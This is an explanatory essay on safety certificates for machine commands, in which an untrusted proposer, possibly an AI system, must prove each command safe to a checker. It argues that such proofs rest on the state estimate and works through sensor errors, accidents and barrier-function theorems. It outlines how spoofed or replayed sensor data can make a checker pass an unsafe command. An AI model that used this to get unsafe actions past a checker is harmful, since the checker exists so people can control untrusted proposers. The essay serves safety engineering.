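# Sensor integrity and state estimates as premises of certified machine commands

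## What a safety certificate takes for granted about the state of a machine

A certified machine command is an instruction to a physical machine, such as "open the valve" or "hold this speed", that comes with a mathematical proof, called the certificate, that carrying it out is safe. A small trusted program, the checker, checks each step of the proof before the command can reach the actuator, the part that moves something, such as a motor, brake or pump. The proposer, which issues the command and its certificate, may be an ordinary controller, a person or an AI system. Nobody has to trust the proposer, because the checker blocks any command with a faulty proof.

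The idea grew out of proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in 1997. An untrusted program comes with a proof that it meets the recipient's safety policy, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed extending this from programs to devices. Secure hardware inside drones, robots and DNA synthesisers would hold "provable contracts" and check each action against a formal rule before the device acts. A synthesiser without a proof would not run. The proposal is attractive because proofs are hard to find but easy to check, so an AI system that nobody understands can find them, and people need to understand only the rule and the checker. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk from the same year, Tegmark (2023) said that one such checker was 350 lines of Python.

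A year later, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) grouped this and several related proposals under the name "guaranteed safe AI". Such a system has three parts besides the AI itself. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, which may be a full proof or a limit on the probability of harm. The guarantee's dependence on the world model matters a great deal for machines that move, and people disagree about whether it makes the approach unworkable for physical action.

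### One command, from proposer to actuator

Suppose the proposer for an automated cart sends the checker a command to hold the cart's speed for the next quarter of a second, along with a certificate. The certificate proves that if the cart is in state s and the world model is right, the command keeps the cart within the specification. The checker verifies each step of the proof and confirms that the command in it is the one the proposer sent. It also has to confirm that s is the cart's current state.

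The state s comes from outside the proof. Software that reads the sensors writes a value for s into memory, and the checker compares the certificate with that value. The checker has no other information about the track. If the certificate matches the value and the proof holds, the command goes to the brakes and motors.

Recent designs for software agents also take the state as an input. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026), a solver evaluates one formula that combines the current "verification state", the proposed action and the safety rules. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, are more careful. Their gate itself writes the statement to be proved, and it requires the action to be safe in every permitted state that fits what the agent can see. Because the system changes during checking, the proof must also cover the states the system could reach in that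 time. (A cart moving at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres during a half-second check.) But a "state" in their formalism is what the tools would return at a given instant, and they note that a single observation can fit different worlds. A proof about readings establishes safety in the world only under further conditions, which they treat separately.

The formal definition in Dalrymple and colleagues has the same gap between observations and states. The AI chooses its actions based on a history of observations, while the world model starts from states. The world model has to connect the two, so it includes a claim about the sensors. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because safety can depend on initial conditions that physics does not supply and that somebody must infer from data.

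Refusing a command can also be unsafe. A program that fails a check can stop and wait, but a cart that has lost its next command is still rolling. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues want a trustworthy backup system that can bring the machine to a safe state. The backup has to start in time, and how soon that is also depends on the machine's state.

### The state and its stand-in

The true state is the set of physical quantities that decide whether a command is safe, as they really are: position, speed, nearby obstacles. A sensor produces a measurement, a number that depends on the true state and on some error. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, write this in the usual way as

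y = h(x) + n

where x is the true state, h describes how the sensor responds to it, and n is noise. An observer is the algorithm that combines measurements with a model of the machine's motion and produces a state estimate, written x̂. The best-known observer is the Kalman filter, which weighs each new measurement against its own prediction according to how noisy the designer has assumed each to be.

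The machine cannot compute the estimation error, x − x̂, because the true state x is unknown. It can compute the innovation, y − h(x̂), which is the difference between the measurement and the observer's prediction of it. The innovation is the closest visible proxy for the error, but it can be zero when the error is not, for example when the measurement and the prediction are both 15 metres too long.

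Control systems normally work from an estimate of the machine's state. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) points out that most implementations depend on observers or noisy measurements, although most of the safety methods it reviews assume that the true state is available.

For a machine with momentum, the safe set contains only the states that count as safe and from which the machine can be kept safe. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) considers the rule that a car should keep at least one foot from other cars. A monitor that checks only whether the distance has dropped below a foot is useless, because by then a collision may be unavoidable. The monitor has to watch the stopping distance, which grows with speed.

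A safety filter is a component that passes safe commands and replaces unsafe ones. The filter in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) takes the car's current state and the input proposed by an arbitrary controller, then applies that input or a modified one. It closely resembles the certified-command device, except that the filter determines whether a command is safe, while the checker requires the proposer to prove it. Both run their test on whatever state they receive. The vehicle filter in *SEO* (2023) receives a distance and an angle to an obstacle, which upstream models have estimated from sensor data. This kind of software is called a perception module, and it is usually a neural network that turns images or point clouds into state estimates.

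### A valid proof and a crash

The cart is moving at 20 m/s on a straight track with an obstacle ahead, and its brakes can decelerate it at 5 m/s². A vehicle with speed v and deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which here is 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres. The safe set is every combination of gap and speed in which the gap to the obstacle exceeds the stopping distance at that speed.

The state estimate puts the gap at 50 metres. The proposer asks to hold speed for a quarter of a second. In that time the cart covers 5 metres, leaving 45, which is more than the 40 it needs to stop. The certificate consists only of this calculation, and the checker confirms it and lets the command through.

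The true gap is 35 metres. At 20 m/s, the cart covers 5 metres in the quarter-second before it brakes, leaving 30 metres. If it then brakes fully at 5 m/s², it hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 30) = 10 m/s.

Every step of the proof is correct. It established that the cart can still stop *if* the gap is 50 metres, the speed is 20 m/s and the brakes deliver 5 m/s², but the gap was not 50 metres. A better command at that moment would not have prevented the crash, because the cart was already outside the safe set. Braking at once would have reduced the impact speed only to about 7 m/s. Paudel and Borquez give two reasons why a filter that runs on the estimate is unsound. The first is that the true state may already be outside the safe set when the filter engages, as it was here. The second is that the error keeps changing as new measurements come in, so a margin that covers it now may not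 cover it a second later.

An error in the speed can also cause a crash. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so if the gap really were 50 metres but the true speed were 23 m/s, the cart would need 52.9 metres to stop. The braking figure belongs to the world model, and if wet rails cut it to 4 m/s², the stopping distance at 20 m/s rises to exactly 50 metres. Engineers can test brakes in the rain before the cart goes into service, but the gap changes from moment to moment and only the sensors can supply it.

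The checker can fix this by treating the estimate as a range rather than a point. If someone can guarantee that the gap estimate is never off by more than 15 metres, the checker can require a proof for every gap between 35 and 65 metres. Such a range is a state enclosure, a computed set that contains the true state whenever its assumptions hold. The hold-speed command now fails because it is unsafe at 35 metres. The cart would have had to brake earlier, when the estimate fell to 55 metres, and would then stop between 0 and 30 metres short of the obstacle. The cart may stop earlier than necessary, but the method is sound. Mitsch and Platzer put intervals of this kind around measured values. *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (2026) calls an estimate "consistent" when the true state lies inside the stated region around it, which is the condition this method depends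 on. Other guarantees are probabilistic. The theorem in *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) guarantees that the true state stays safe over a finite period with probability at least 1 − α, given a statistical bound on the estimation error.

All of these improve on a bare estimate, but they rely on a guarantee about its error. Whether anyone can give that guarantee depends on why the estimate is wrong.

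### Four ways to read 50 metres when the gap is 35

Noise is a comparatively mild sensor error. A laser rangefinder that fires repeatedly at the same wall returns slightly different distances each time. If these readings have a standard deviation of half a metre, and their errors are independent and centred on zero, the average of 25 readings has a standard deviation of a tenth of a metre. Noise alone will practically never make this instrument report 50 metres when the true distance is 35.

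A broken sensor can easily make the state estimate wrong. The rangefinder may freeze at 50 metres while the cart keeps moving, or a knock may shift its mounting. Averaging the readings does not correct a frozen value. Accidents have happened in which the control logic worked as designed but acted on a wrong reading like this.

Software can also misread a correct signal. Suppose a glass door is 35 metres ahead of the cart and a brick wall is 50 metres ahead. The rangefinder's laser light passes through the glass and reflects off the brick, so the rangefinder correctly measures the distance to the wall as 50 metres, to within a few centimetres. The software then wrongly infers that the track is clear for 50 metres. Perception modules constantly make inferences of this kind, such as from pixels to "road", and they can get them wrong even when the sensor is working perfectly.

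The last possibility is deception by someone who wants the cart to crash. In a spoofing attack, they feed the rangefinder a false light pulse that registers as a real echo. If the false pulse displaces the genuine echo and arrives about 100 nanoseconds later than it would have, it adds the fatal 15 metres to the measured distance, because light travels the extra 30 metres of the round trip in that time. In a replay attack, they cut into the cable and substitute genuine measurements from an hour ago, when the track was clear.

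A single error bound, however generous, does not cover all four. Engineers usually get such a bound by comparing many readings with surveyed distances and then fitting a distribution or taking a high percentile, so it describes only the process that produced those readings. Under a fitted Gaussian with a standard deviation of half a metre, an error of 15 metres is thirty standard deviations out and would not be expected in the lifetime of the universe. An attacker, however, chooses the error, can do so after learning the bound, and can wait for the moment when it does the most harm.

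The observer's computed uncertainty does not reveal false readings. In the Kalman filter equations that Paudel and Borquez set out, this uncertainty follows from the motion model and the assumed noise levels. The readings affect it only through the point around which the filter linearises its equations. For a cart that measures its distance along a straight track, they do not affect it at all, so the uncertainty is the same whether the readings are true or false. An alternative, the H∞ filter, drops the assumption of Gaussian noise and guards against the worst case among unknown disturbances, but it protects against an adversary only within the assumed limits. If the designer assumed disturbances of at most one metre, the guarantee does not cover an attacker who adds 15 metres.

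Adding sensors raises a related problem, because the expected gain in reliability depends on their failures being independent. If two components each fail at most once in n uses and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n². Dalrymple and colleagues use this to show how an autonomous vehicle could gain reliability by combining lidar (laser ranging), cameras and radar. With two independent sensors, one failure in a thousand becomes one in a million. But two laser rangefinders behind the same bumper can both miss a glass door, and an attacker who has compromised one has every reason to attack the other. Tegmark and Omohundro cite John von Neumann's work on building reliable systems from unreliable parts, which assumed random failure, and list its extension to deliberate attack among the unsolved problems.

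Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple rule for carrying doubt about a premise over to the conclusion. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand and a thousand steps, the guaranteed probability is only about 37 per cent, so ε has to be very small. Calibration can supply a value of ε for sensor noise, but it is hard to see where one would come from for a person at the trackside with a laser. A bound can still cover deception if physics or the design of the machine limits what an attacker can do to the estimate, though calibration data do not contain that limit.

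### How large, from where, and whether true

"Can we trust the sensor?" runs together three questions that engineers answer by quite different means.

One question is how large the error in a state estimate can be. The answer is a number or a set that holds under certain conditions, such as an error of at most a metre as long as the instrument behaves as it did in calibration. State enclosures are answers of this kind. In satellite positioning, the answer takes the form of navigation integrity, a quantified limit on the chance that the position error exceeds a stated bound without a warning.

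Another is whether the data came unaltered from the right device. This property is called authenticity, and cryptographic signatures are the standard tool for checking it. If the device has kept its key secret, a valid signature on a range of 50 metres shows that nobody changed the number as it travelled along the cable. It doesn't protect against the glass door or the late light pulse, because the rangefinder signs whatever it measured. An old recording also passes the signature check unless the message includes something that shows when it was made. One application that Tegmark and Omohundro suggest is "geofenced" hardware, which operates only in permitted places and relies on a secured GPS module to measure its location. The module's signature would show which module computed the coordinates, but not whether the radio signals that reached the antenna were genuine.

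The cart's safety depends on whether the data are true, that is, whether there really are 50 clear metres of track ahead of it now. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise that this needs separate work. Their list of challenges includes "provably valid sensors", because someone might hack a single camera and alter its video stream, and they suggest checking several sensors against one another. In 2023 they described an ultimate goal, not yet achieved, of extremely high confidence in the state of a physical system, attested by signatures and checkable proofs. Neither the reading of 50 metres nor the signature on it can establish whether the track is clear. That takes other evidence about the same stretch of track, such as a second sensor whose signal does not pass through glass, or a test that the rangefinder would fail if its echoes were not real.

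## Accidents in which correct logic acted on a false state

Machines already test conditions before they act. An airliner's computers keep the thrust reversers shut until the wheels are on the runway, and a planetary lander's software keeps the engines burning until a leg touches the ground. Such a test is a gate, which either allows an action or blocks it. The machines in the six accidents below used no certificates, but their gates depended on a state estimate, as a checker would.

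A gate can wrongly permit a dangerous action because the state estimate makes it look safe, or wrongly refuse a necessary action because the estimate makes it look dangerous. Designers can often make one of these failures rarer only by making the other more common.

### Two landers that cut their engines too early

NASA never heard from its Mars Polar Lander after the scheduled landing on 3 December 1999. The *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, traced the probable cause to the condition for shutting down the descent engines. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. Each of the three legs therefore had a magnetic sensor, which the software read every 10 milliseconds. Two touchdown readings in a row from any one leg set a variable to "true". Once the radar sensed an altitude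 of 40 metres, the software would shut down the engines if that variable was true and the sensor had passed a health check.

The false reading came earlier, at about 1,500 metres, when the legs swung out into position while the lander was still hanging from its parachute. The jolt could trip the sensors. In tests the false signal lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds on average, and any signal of 20 milliseconds or more always produced two readings in a row. The software set the variable to "true" and never reset it. At 40 metres, the health check tested only whether the sensor was reading "touchdown" at that moment. It wasn't, so the sensor passed, and the software shut the engines down because the stored value was still "true". The lander was descending at about 13 metres per second, and without thrust it would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

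This account is a reconstruction, because the lander sent no data during its descent. The board had little doubt about it but could not rule out other causes, such as a loss of control or a landing site too rough to survive. After the loss, engineers twice deployed the legs of a sister lander in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. In each test, at least one leg gave a false signal that lasted long enough to have stopped the engines.

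Whether a proof of the code would have saved the lander depends on which requirements the proof used. The system requirements prohibited any use of the touchdown data until the lander was close to the surface, but the software requirements derived from them omitted this prohibition. The code met the software requirements as written, so a proof against them would probably have succeeded. A proof against the system requirements would have failed and exposed the missing reset, which engineers later added for the next lander with a single line of code.

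The Polar Lander had a specification error as well as a false reading. Checking the premise that two touchdown readings in a row mean a leg is on the ground would have exposed the danger. Leg tests had already contradicted it, but the mechanical engineers may never have told the software engineers. Before the landing, JPL assembled more than 50 senior experts to look for ways it could fail. They listed a premature touchdown signal as one, but the contractor's description of the software reassured them.

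The European Space Agency's test lander Schiaparelli crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016 after its software calculated that it was below ground. *ExoMars 2016*, by the inquiry's chairman (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), traces the error to the opening of the parachute, when the capsule rotated faster than its motion sensor could measure. The sensor flagged the reading as saturated. While the flag was set, the software assumed a steady rotation at the maximum measurable rate, although the capsule was swinging back and forth. This made the estimated orientation wrong by about 165 degrees, so the software calculated that the capsule was nearly upside down.

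The error did no harm until the radar came on almost a minute later. The radar measured the distance to the ground along the capsule's axis, and the software multiplied that distance by the cosine of the estimated tilt to get an altitude. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so the software would calculate that a capsule 3.7 kilometres up was roughly 3.6 kilometres underground. The software was designed to release the parachute when the altitude fell below a limit, and to cut the thrusters when the capsule's energy, computed from its altitude and speed, fell below a threshold. The negative altitude satisfied both conditions. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, the thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of 30. The capsule then fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the surface at around 150 metres per second.

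One software check did catch the contradiction between the radar and the motion sensor, which disagreed for more than five seconds. The designers had assumed that a disagreement would mean a faulty radar, but the radar was right. The lander could not land without its radar, so after the time limit the software used the radar data anyway and combined them with the wrong orientation.

Tolker-Nielsen reports that the software "performed as expected", apart from a sign error inherited from its specification that did not affect the outcome. A proof that the code matched its specification would therefore not have prevented this crash. The motion sensor had not broken either. The useful premise would have been that the capsule never rotates faster than the sensor can measure or, failing that, that the saturation flag clears within 15 milliseconds. The designers believed the 15-millisecond figure,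 but nobody had measured it when the sensor was delivered. The inquiry thought the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had cleared that quickly.

A much simpler premise, that altitude cannot be negative, would also have exposed the fault. The inquiry recommended checking for negative altitudes and for a drop from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in a second. Such checks are simple and worth having, but they catch only absurd values. An orientation error of 60 degrees would have halved the computed altitude to 1.85 kilometres, which is plausible for a descending lander.

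### One sensor on the 737 MAX

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle at which its wings meet the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wings stall and lose lift. The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if the measured angle was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

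On 29 October 2018, MCAS repeatedly pushed down the nose of Lion Air flight 610 although the aircraft's true angle of attack did not require it, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. Indonesia's investigators found that the sensor was misaligned (Bellamy, 2019) and that pilot training and the design and certification of MCAS had also contributed. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after MCAS again acted on a false angle, killing 157 people. The recorded angles from the left and right sensors diverged ten seconds after the aircraft lifted its nose for take-off, according to Aviation Safety Network.

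A proof that MCAS lowers the nose whenever its sensor reads too high would have held on both accident flights. A proof that this prevents a stall could also be valid, given the premise that the sensor in use is correct. Anyone writing down that premise would have had to explain why the software ignored a second sensor measuring the same angle. Comparing the two sensors would not have shown which one was wrong, but MCAS could have left the nose alone whenever they disagreed, because pilots could manage without it in ordinary flight.

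The accidents also involved a false premise about how quickly pilots would respond. Boeing had followed official guidance that they would do so within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that the design assumptions about crew response "turned out to be incorrect". This is a specification error. A better sensor would have kept it from mattering on that flight, but any safety case that counted on pilots to undo a false activation depended on the premise being true.

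How much the crews contributed to the accidents is still disputed. Ethiopian investigators blamed Boeing alone in their report, which French and American investigators sharply criticised (AviationPros, *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, 2023). The American safety board contested several of the report's findings and held that it had paid too little attention to human performance (NTSB, 2023). Both the Ethiopian and Indonesian investigations found that the aircraft's systems had received a false angle-of-attack reading.

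### Braking withheld at Warsaw

Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm on 14 September 1993. The crew had been warned of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and came in faster than usual, as their manual instructed. After touchdown they needed the spoilers, panels that rise from the wings to reduce lift, and the thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Deploying either in the air could be disastrous, so the control logic blocked both until the landing gear registered contact with the ground.

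In Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 touched down so lightly that its left landing gear leg did not compress enough for the computer to register a landing. According to the official findings in *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, this delayed the spoilers and reversers by about nine seconds. At 70 metres per second, an airliner covers 630 metres in that time. *The A320 Accident in Warsaw* describes how the wheel brakes became effective only 13 seconds after touchdown, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway and over an earth bank. Two of the 70 people on board died, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-211 D-AIPN, Tuesday 14 September 1993*.

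Here the gate wrongly blocked the spoilers and reversers from deploying. The sensor reading was accurate, since the left leg was not compressed far enough, but the rule wrongly treated this as a sign that the aircraft was still flying. A proof that the spoilers and reversers never deploy without enough compression would have been valid, and that property held throughout the accident.

Engineers could have fully proved the requirement against deployment in the air and still missed the fault, because that requirement doesn't cover braking after touchdown. To catch the fault, they would also have had to specify that braking be available soon after touchdown. To prove this, they would have had to assume that an aircraft on the runway always compresses its landing gear enough, and a fast, light landing is an obvious counterexample.

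The Polar Lander's gate had the opposite bias. A signal from any one leg could stop its engines, because its designers feared it would tip over if they kept running after touchdown. At Warsaw, a missing signal from one leg was enough to hold back the braking, because the designers were more afraid of it deploying in flight. Both choices make sense, but each left the machine exposed to the error its designers had worried about less. Widening the state estimate to include both flying and rolling does not remove the conflict, because a checker that cannot rule out either state cannot prove that deploying or withholding the spoilers is safe.

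### Iced probes over the Atlantic

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, was cruising at 35,000 feet on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The measured speeds became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to "alternate law", a mode with fewer automatic protections. *Final Report* (2012), by the French accident investigators, the BEA, places these events first in the accident sequence. The crew, who did not connect the missing speeds with the right procedure, then made control inputs that destabilised the aircraft's path. Within four and a half minutes the aircraft fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

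Unlike MCAS, this aircraft's flight control system compared several measurements and stopped using them when they disagreed. Flight Safety Foundation describes the system as "reacting as designed" when it rejected the air data. But the extra probes did not protect against ice, because they were all exposed to the same weather. The disagreement showed that something was wrong, but if the ice had affected every probe in the same way, the readings could have agreed on a false speed and the comparison would not have detected the error.

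The autopilot's gate stopped automatic flight on an aircraft that had been flying normally a moment before. The refusal was wrong in that narrow sense, but the designers are hard to fault, since an autopilot that trusts false speeds can also cause a crash. The Schiaparelli software encountered a similar contradiction and continued to use the bad estimate, while the A330's design left the pilots to handle the problem.

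The disconnection logic met its specification, and the readings it rejected were unreliable, so a proof of the logic would have succeeded without changing the outcome. Proving the rest of the flight safe would also have required the premise that the crew could control the aircraft without reliable speeds. According to AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the captain had left the cockpit before the probes iced over, so the two copilots had to take over.

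## Safety proved for the estimate and safety proved for the true state

Each of those machines acted on a false picture of its own state. Safety theorems in control theory allow for this to very different degrees. Two theorems may both conclude that a machine "stays safe" when one is about the machine and the other is about numbers in its memory. Write C for the safe set, x for the true state and x̂ for the state estimate. Most results then take one of three forms:

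- Estimate-only: if every command passes a test at x̂, then x̂ stays in C.
- Bounded-error: if x is always within a distance ε of x̂, and every command passes a stricter test, then x stays in C.
- Probabilistic: if the error x − x̂ follows a stated distribution, then x is in C with probability at least 1 − δ.

The cart crashed after its estimated gap was 50 metres when the true gap was 35, but the crash refutes none of the three kinds of theorem. The estimate-only theorem holds because the estimated gap was always long enough to stop in. A bounded-error theorem with ε set at 3 metres and a probabilistic theorem that assumed half a metre of Gaussian noise also hold, because their premises were false. But those two theorems include a condition on the sensor that someone can test, while the estimate-only theorem includes no condition on the sensor.

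### Control barrier functions

Many of these theorems use a control barrier function, which gives every state a score. The score is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. For the cart, a natural score is the spare distance, meaning the gap d minus the stopping distance at speed v:

B = d − v²/10

At 50 metres and 20 m/s, B is 10 metres. At 35 metres it is −5.

To keep B from going negative, a safety filter limits how fast it may fall:

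rate of change of B ≥ −kB

where k is a positive constant that the designer picks. When B is large it may fall quickly, but as it approaches zero the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so B can shrink towards zero without crossing it. (The general theory allows other increasing functions of B in place of kB.)

The gap shrinks at v metres per second. If the command is an acceleration u, the spare distance changes at the rate −v − (v/5)u, where −v is the rate when the cart coasts and −(v/5)u is the effect of the command. Under full braking, u = −5 and the two terms cancel, because the gap and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate.

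With k = 2 per second, an estimated gap of 50 metres and a speed of 20 m/s, the inequality becomes −20 − 4u ≥ −20, so u ≤ 0. The cart may hold its speed but not accelerate, and a moment later it will have to start braking. At the true gap of 35 metres, the same inequality requires u ≤ −7.5, which is harder braking than the cart can deliver.

A filter built on this inequality replaces an unsafe command with the nearest one that satisfies it. B is a valid barrier function only if, at every state in the safe set, some available command satisfies the inequality. For complicated machines, finding such a function takes much of the effort.

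### Where the error bound enters

The inequality must hold at the true state, but the filter can only evaluate it at the estimate. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) shows how much stricter the test at the estimate has to be.

Write the rate of change of B as F(x) + G(x)u, where F is the drift (−v for the cart) and G is the effect of each unit of command (−v/5). The true state stays safe if

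c(x, u) = F(x) + G(x)u + kB(x) ≥ 0.

The value of c at the true state can't be lower than its value at the estimate minus the largest possible difference between the two:

c(x, u) ≥ c(x̂, u) − |c(x, u) − c(x̂, u)|.

Two facts limit that difference. One is the error bound ε, the greatest possible distance between x and x̂. The other is how steep the functions are. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most it can change per unit of change in its input. If F, G and kB have Lipschitz constants L_F, L_G and L_B, then an error of at most ε changes F by at most L_F ε, changes kB by at most L_B ε, and changes G(x)u by at most L_G ε|u|. Adding these up gives the measurement-robust test:

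F(x̂) + G(x̂)u + kB(x̂) ≥ ε(L_F + L_B + L_G|u|).

Any command that satisfies the inequality with the added margin also satisfies the original inequality at the true state, provided that state lies within ε of the estimate. When ε is zero, the condition reduces to the ordinary barrier condition. The margin grows with the size of the command because an error in the state estimate causes an error in the command's predicted effect, and a larger command magnifies that error.

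Solving the test for ε gives the largest error that a machine can tolerate. Some command will pass as long as ε is smaller than |G(x̂)|/L_G or smaller than (F(x̂) + kB(x̂))/(L_F + L_B). In the first case, the error is too small to leave doubt about which way the command pushes B, so a strong enough command will pass. In the second, the machine is safe enough while drifting with no command applied. This calculation assumes that commands can be arbitrarily strong, but real brakes have limited force.

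The theorem has other premises besides ε. Dean and colleagues assume that each measurement corresponds to only one state. The glass door breaks this assumption, since a clear track of 50 metres and a door at 35 metres produce the same laser reading. The bound also has to hold at every state, whereas machine learning models are usually evaluated by their average error. The Lipschitz constants have to be correct too. In their simulation of a Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled vehicle, Dean and colleagues estimated these constants from the steepest slopes between points on a grid. These estimates can be too low if the function is steeper somewhere between those points.

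One simulated test used a camera model learned from 800 labelled images. The robust filter kept the Segway safe, and the ordinary filter did not. The assumed error bound was 0.2, but the largest error during the robust filter's run was 0.201, so strictly the theorem did not cover that run.

### A Segway that stayed safe only on paper

Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tested the method on a real Segway. The vehicle had to stay within 2 metres of its starting point while its driver commanded a steady 1 m/s forwards. An onboard stereo camera estimated its position. They set the error bound at 0.4 metres after comparing these estimates with measurements from a motion-capture system, which they treated as the truth.

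A Segway can't stop at will because it has to stay balanced while it slows down. Their filter therefore simulated a backup controller one second ahead and accepted a state as safe only if the backup could balance the vehicle within the limit in that time. They ran it with and without the measurement-robust margin.

Without the margin, the estimated position stayed inside the limit throughout, but the real Segway crossed it after 6.7 seconds. The filter had kept the estimate safe, which is all that a theorem about the estimate alone guarantees. With the margin, both the estimate and the vehicle stayed inside the limit.

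The experiment shows the mechanism clearly, but it doesn't measure how often the robust filter would fail. The 0.4-metre error bound came from data on one camera, and the filter could not detect when the error exceeded it. Cosner and colleagues also estimated some of their Lipschitz constants by sampling.

### What the margin costs the cart

Suppose that the cart's gap estimate can be wrong by up to 3 metres and its speed estimate by up to 0.5 m/s. At an estimated 20 m/s the true speed may be 20.5, so the cart may need 20.5²/10 = 42 metres to stop, and the true gap may be 3 metres shorter than it looks. The estimated gap must therefore be at least

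20.5²/10 + 3 ≈ 45 metres

before anyone can prove that the cart is still able to stop. With perfect sensors, 40 metres would do.

The hold-speed command needs more room, because the cart may cover another 5.1 metres in the quarter of a second that the command lasts. The checker can pass it only if the estimated gap is at least 50.2 metres, so it refuses the original command at 50. If the estimate was exactly right, that command was safe, and a checker with the true gap would pass it down to 45 metres. At 20 m/s, the extra 5 metres mean braking about a quarter of a second sooner, which is a minor drawback compared with a crash.

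Other refusals restrict the cart more. If the cart brakes at an estimated 45 metres and the errors are in its favour, it stops 10 metres short of the obstacle. It can then creep forward, but with a range error of 3 metres, no command can be certified if it would bring the cart within 3 metres of anything by its own estimate. A cart that has to dock at a loading platform needs a better sensor for the last few metres, however slowly it moves.

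When the estimated gap is below 45 metres, the checker can't certify even full braking because the true state may already be unsafe, so the backup has to brake without a certificate. This can happen even when there is no danger. If the error swings from 3 metres too long to 3 metres too short between readings, it lowers the estimated gap by 6 metres while staying within the bound. The checker can avoid some of these false alarms by keeping earlier state enclosures and combining them with new ones.

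The distance required also depends on how the proof handles the error. The 45-metre figure comes from checking every combination of gap and speed within the bounds, which is easy for a cart. The formula with Lipschitz constants is easier to use on complicated machines but cruder. For the cart with k = 2 and a top speed of 20.5 m/s, it would require about 56 metres before even full braking satisfied it. The extra 11 metres come from assuming that every function is at its steepest and every error does the most harm at the same time, which doesn't happen in any possible state of the cart.

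### A proof that states its sensing premise

The error bound can also go into the theorem itself. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, did this for wheeled robots that move among obstacles. They used a theorem prover for hybrid systems, which combine a program's separate decisions with continuous physical motion. Their modelling language can let a position sensor deliver any value within an error range, and a proof then has to hold whichever value it delivers. For the cart, a theorem in this style would read:

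Suppose the estimated distance to the obstacle, d̂, is within 3 m of the true distance, and the estimated speed, v̂, is within 0.5 m/s of the true speed. If the brakes decelerate the cart at 5 m/s² or more and d̂ > (v̂ + 0.5)²/10 + 3, then full braking stops the cart before the obstacle.

Mitsch and colleagues use symbols rather than numbers for the bounds, so one proof covers a family of robots, and fitting a better sensor doesn't necessarily require proving everything again. For moving obstacles, they explicitly assume a known top speed and prove "passive safety", meaning that the robot is never moving when a collision happens. Another version covers robots whose sensors detect only part of their surroundings and limits the robot's responsibility accordingly.

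They claim that collisions can never occur "as long as the robot fits to the model", but say that verification cannot show whether a model is realistic. To check this, they propose monitors that compare the running robot with the model. These monitors help with weak brakes, which show up as too little deceleration, but help less with a false position, because their data come from the same sensors.

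With a theorem of this form, the checker for a certified command can verify the whole implication, including the arithmetic on d̂ and v̂, but the premise |d − d̂| ≤ 3 has to come from another source.

### Margins that do not need the error bound

What if nobody knows the bound? The "robust control barrier functions" in *Safety Under State Uncertainty* replace the margin ε(L_F + L_B + L_G|u|) with one that doesn't contain ε, such as

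γ₁|G| + γ₂|G|²

where the designer chooses γ₁ and γ₂. The idea is to treat a wrong estimate as a wrong command. The controller issues the command that suits x̂ when it should have issued the one that suits x. If the two commands differ by e, the rate of change of B suffers by at most |G|e.

If e is no larger than γ₁, the margin covers all of it and the true state stays in the original safe set. If e is larger, the greatest possible shortfall is (e − γ₁)²/(4γ₂), whatever the value of G. B can then go negative, but no lower than −(e − γ₁)²/(4kγ₂), so the theorem guarantees only that the true state stays in an enlarged safe set. Above a second threshold for e, the theorem gives no guarantee. The designer can build the filter without knowing the error, but has to know it to tell which guarantee applies.

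An enlarged safe set can include states that lead to a collision. If the cart's set grows to include every state with B ≥ −5, it includes a gap of 35 metres at 20 m/s, where full braking still ends in a collision at 7 m/s. The designer can make the original set smaller so that the enlarged one is still acceptable, but how much smaller depends on the estimation error, so the designer still needs a bound on that error.

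The method offers a gradual loss of safety instead of a sudden one. The measurement-robust theorem of Dean and colleagues gives no guarantee once the error exceeds its bound, and for large errors there may be no function that satisfies its condition. A robust barrier function exists whenever an ordinary one does, but this result also assumes commands of unlimited strength.

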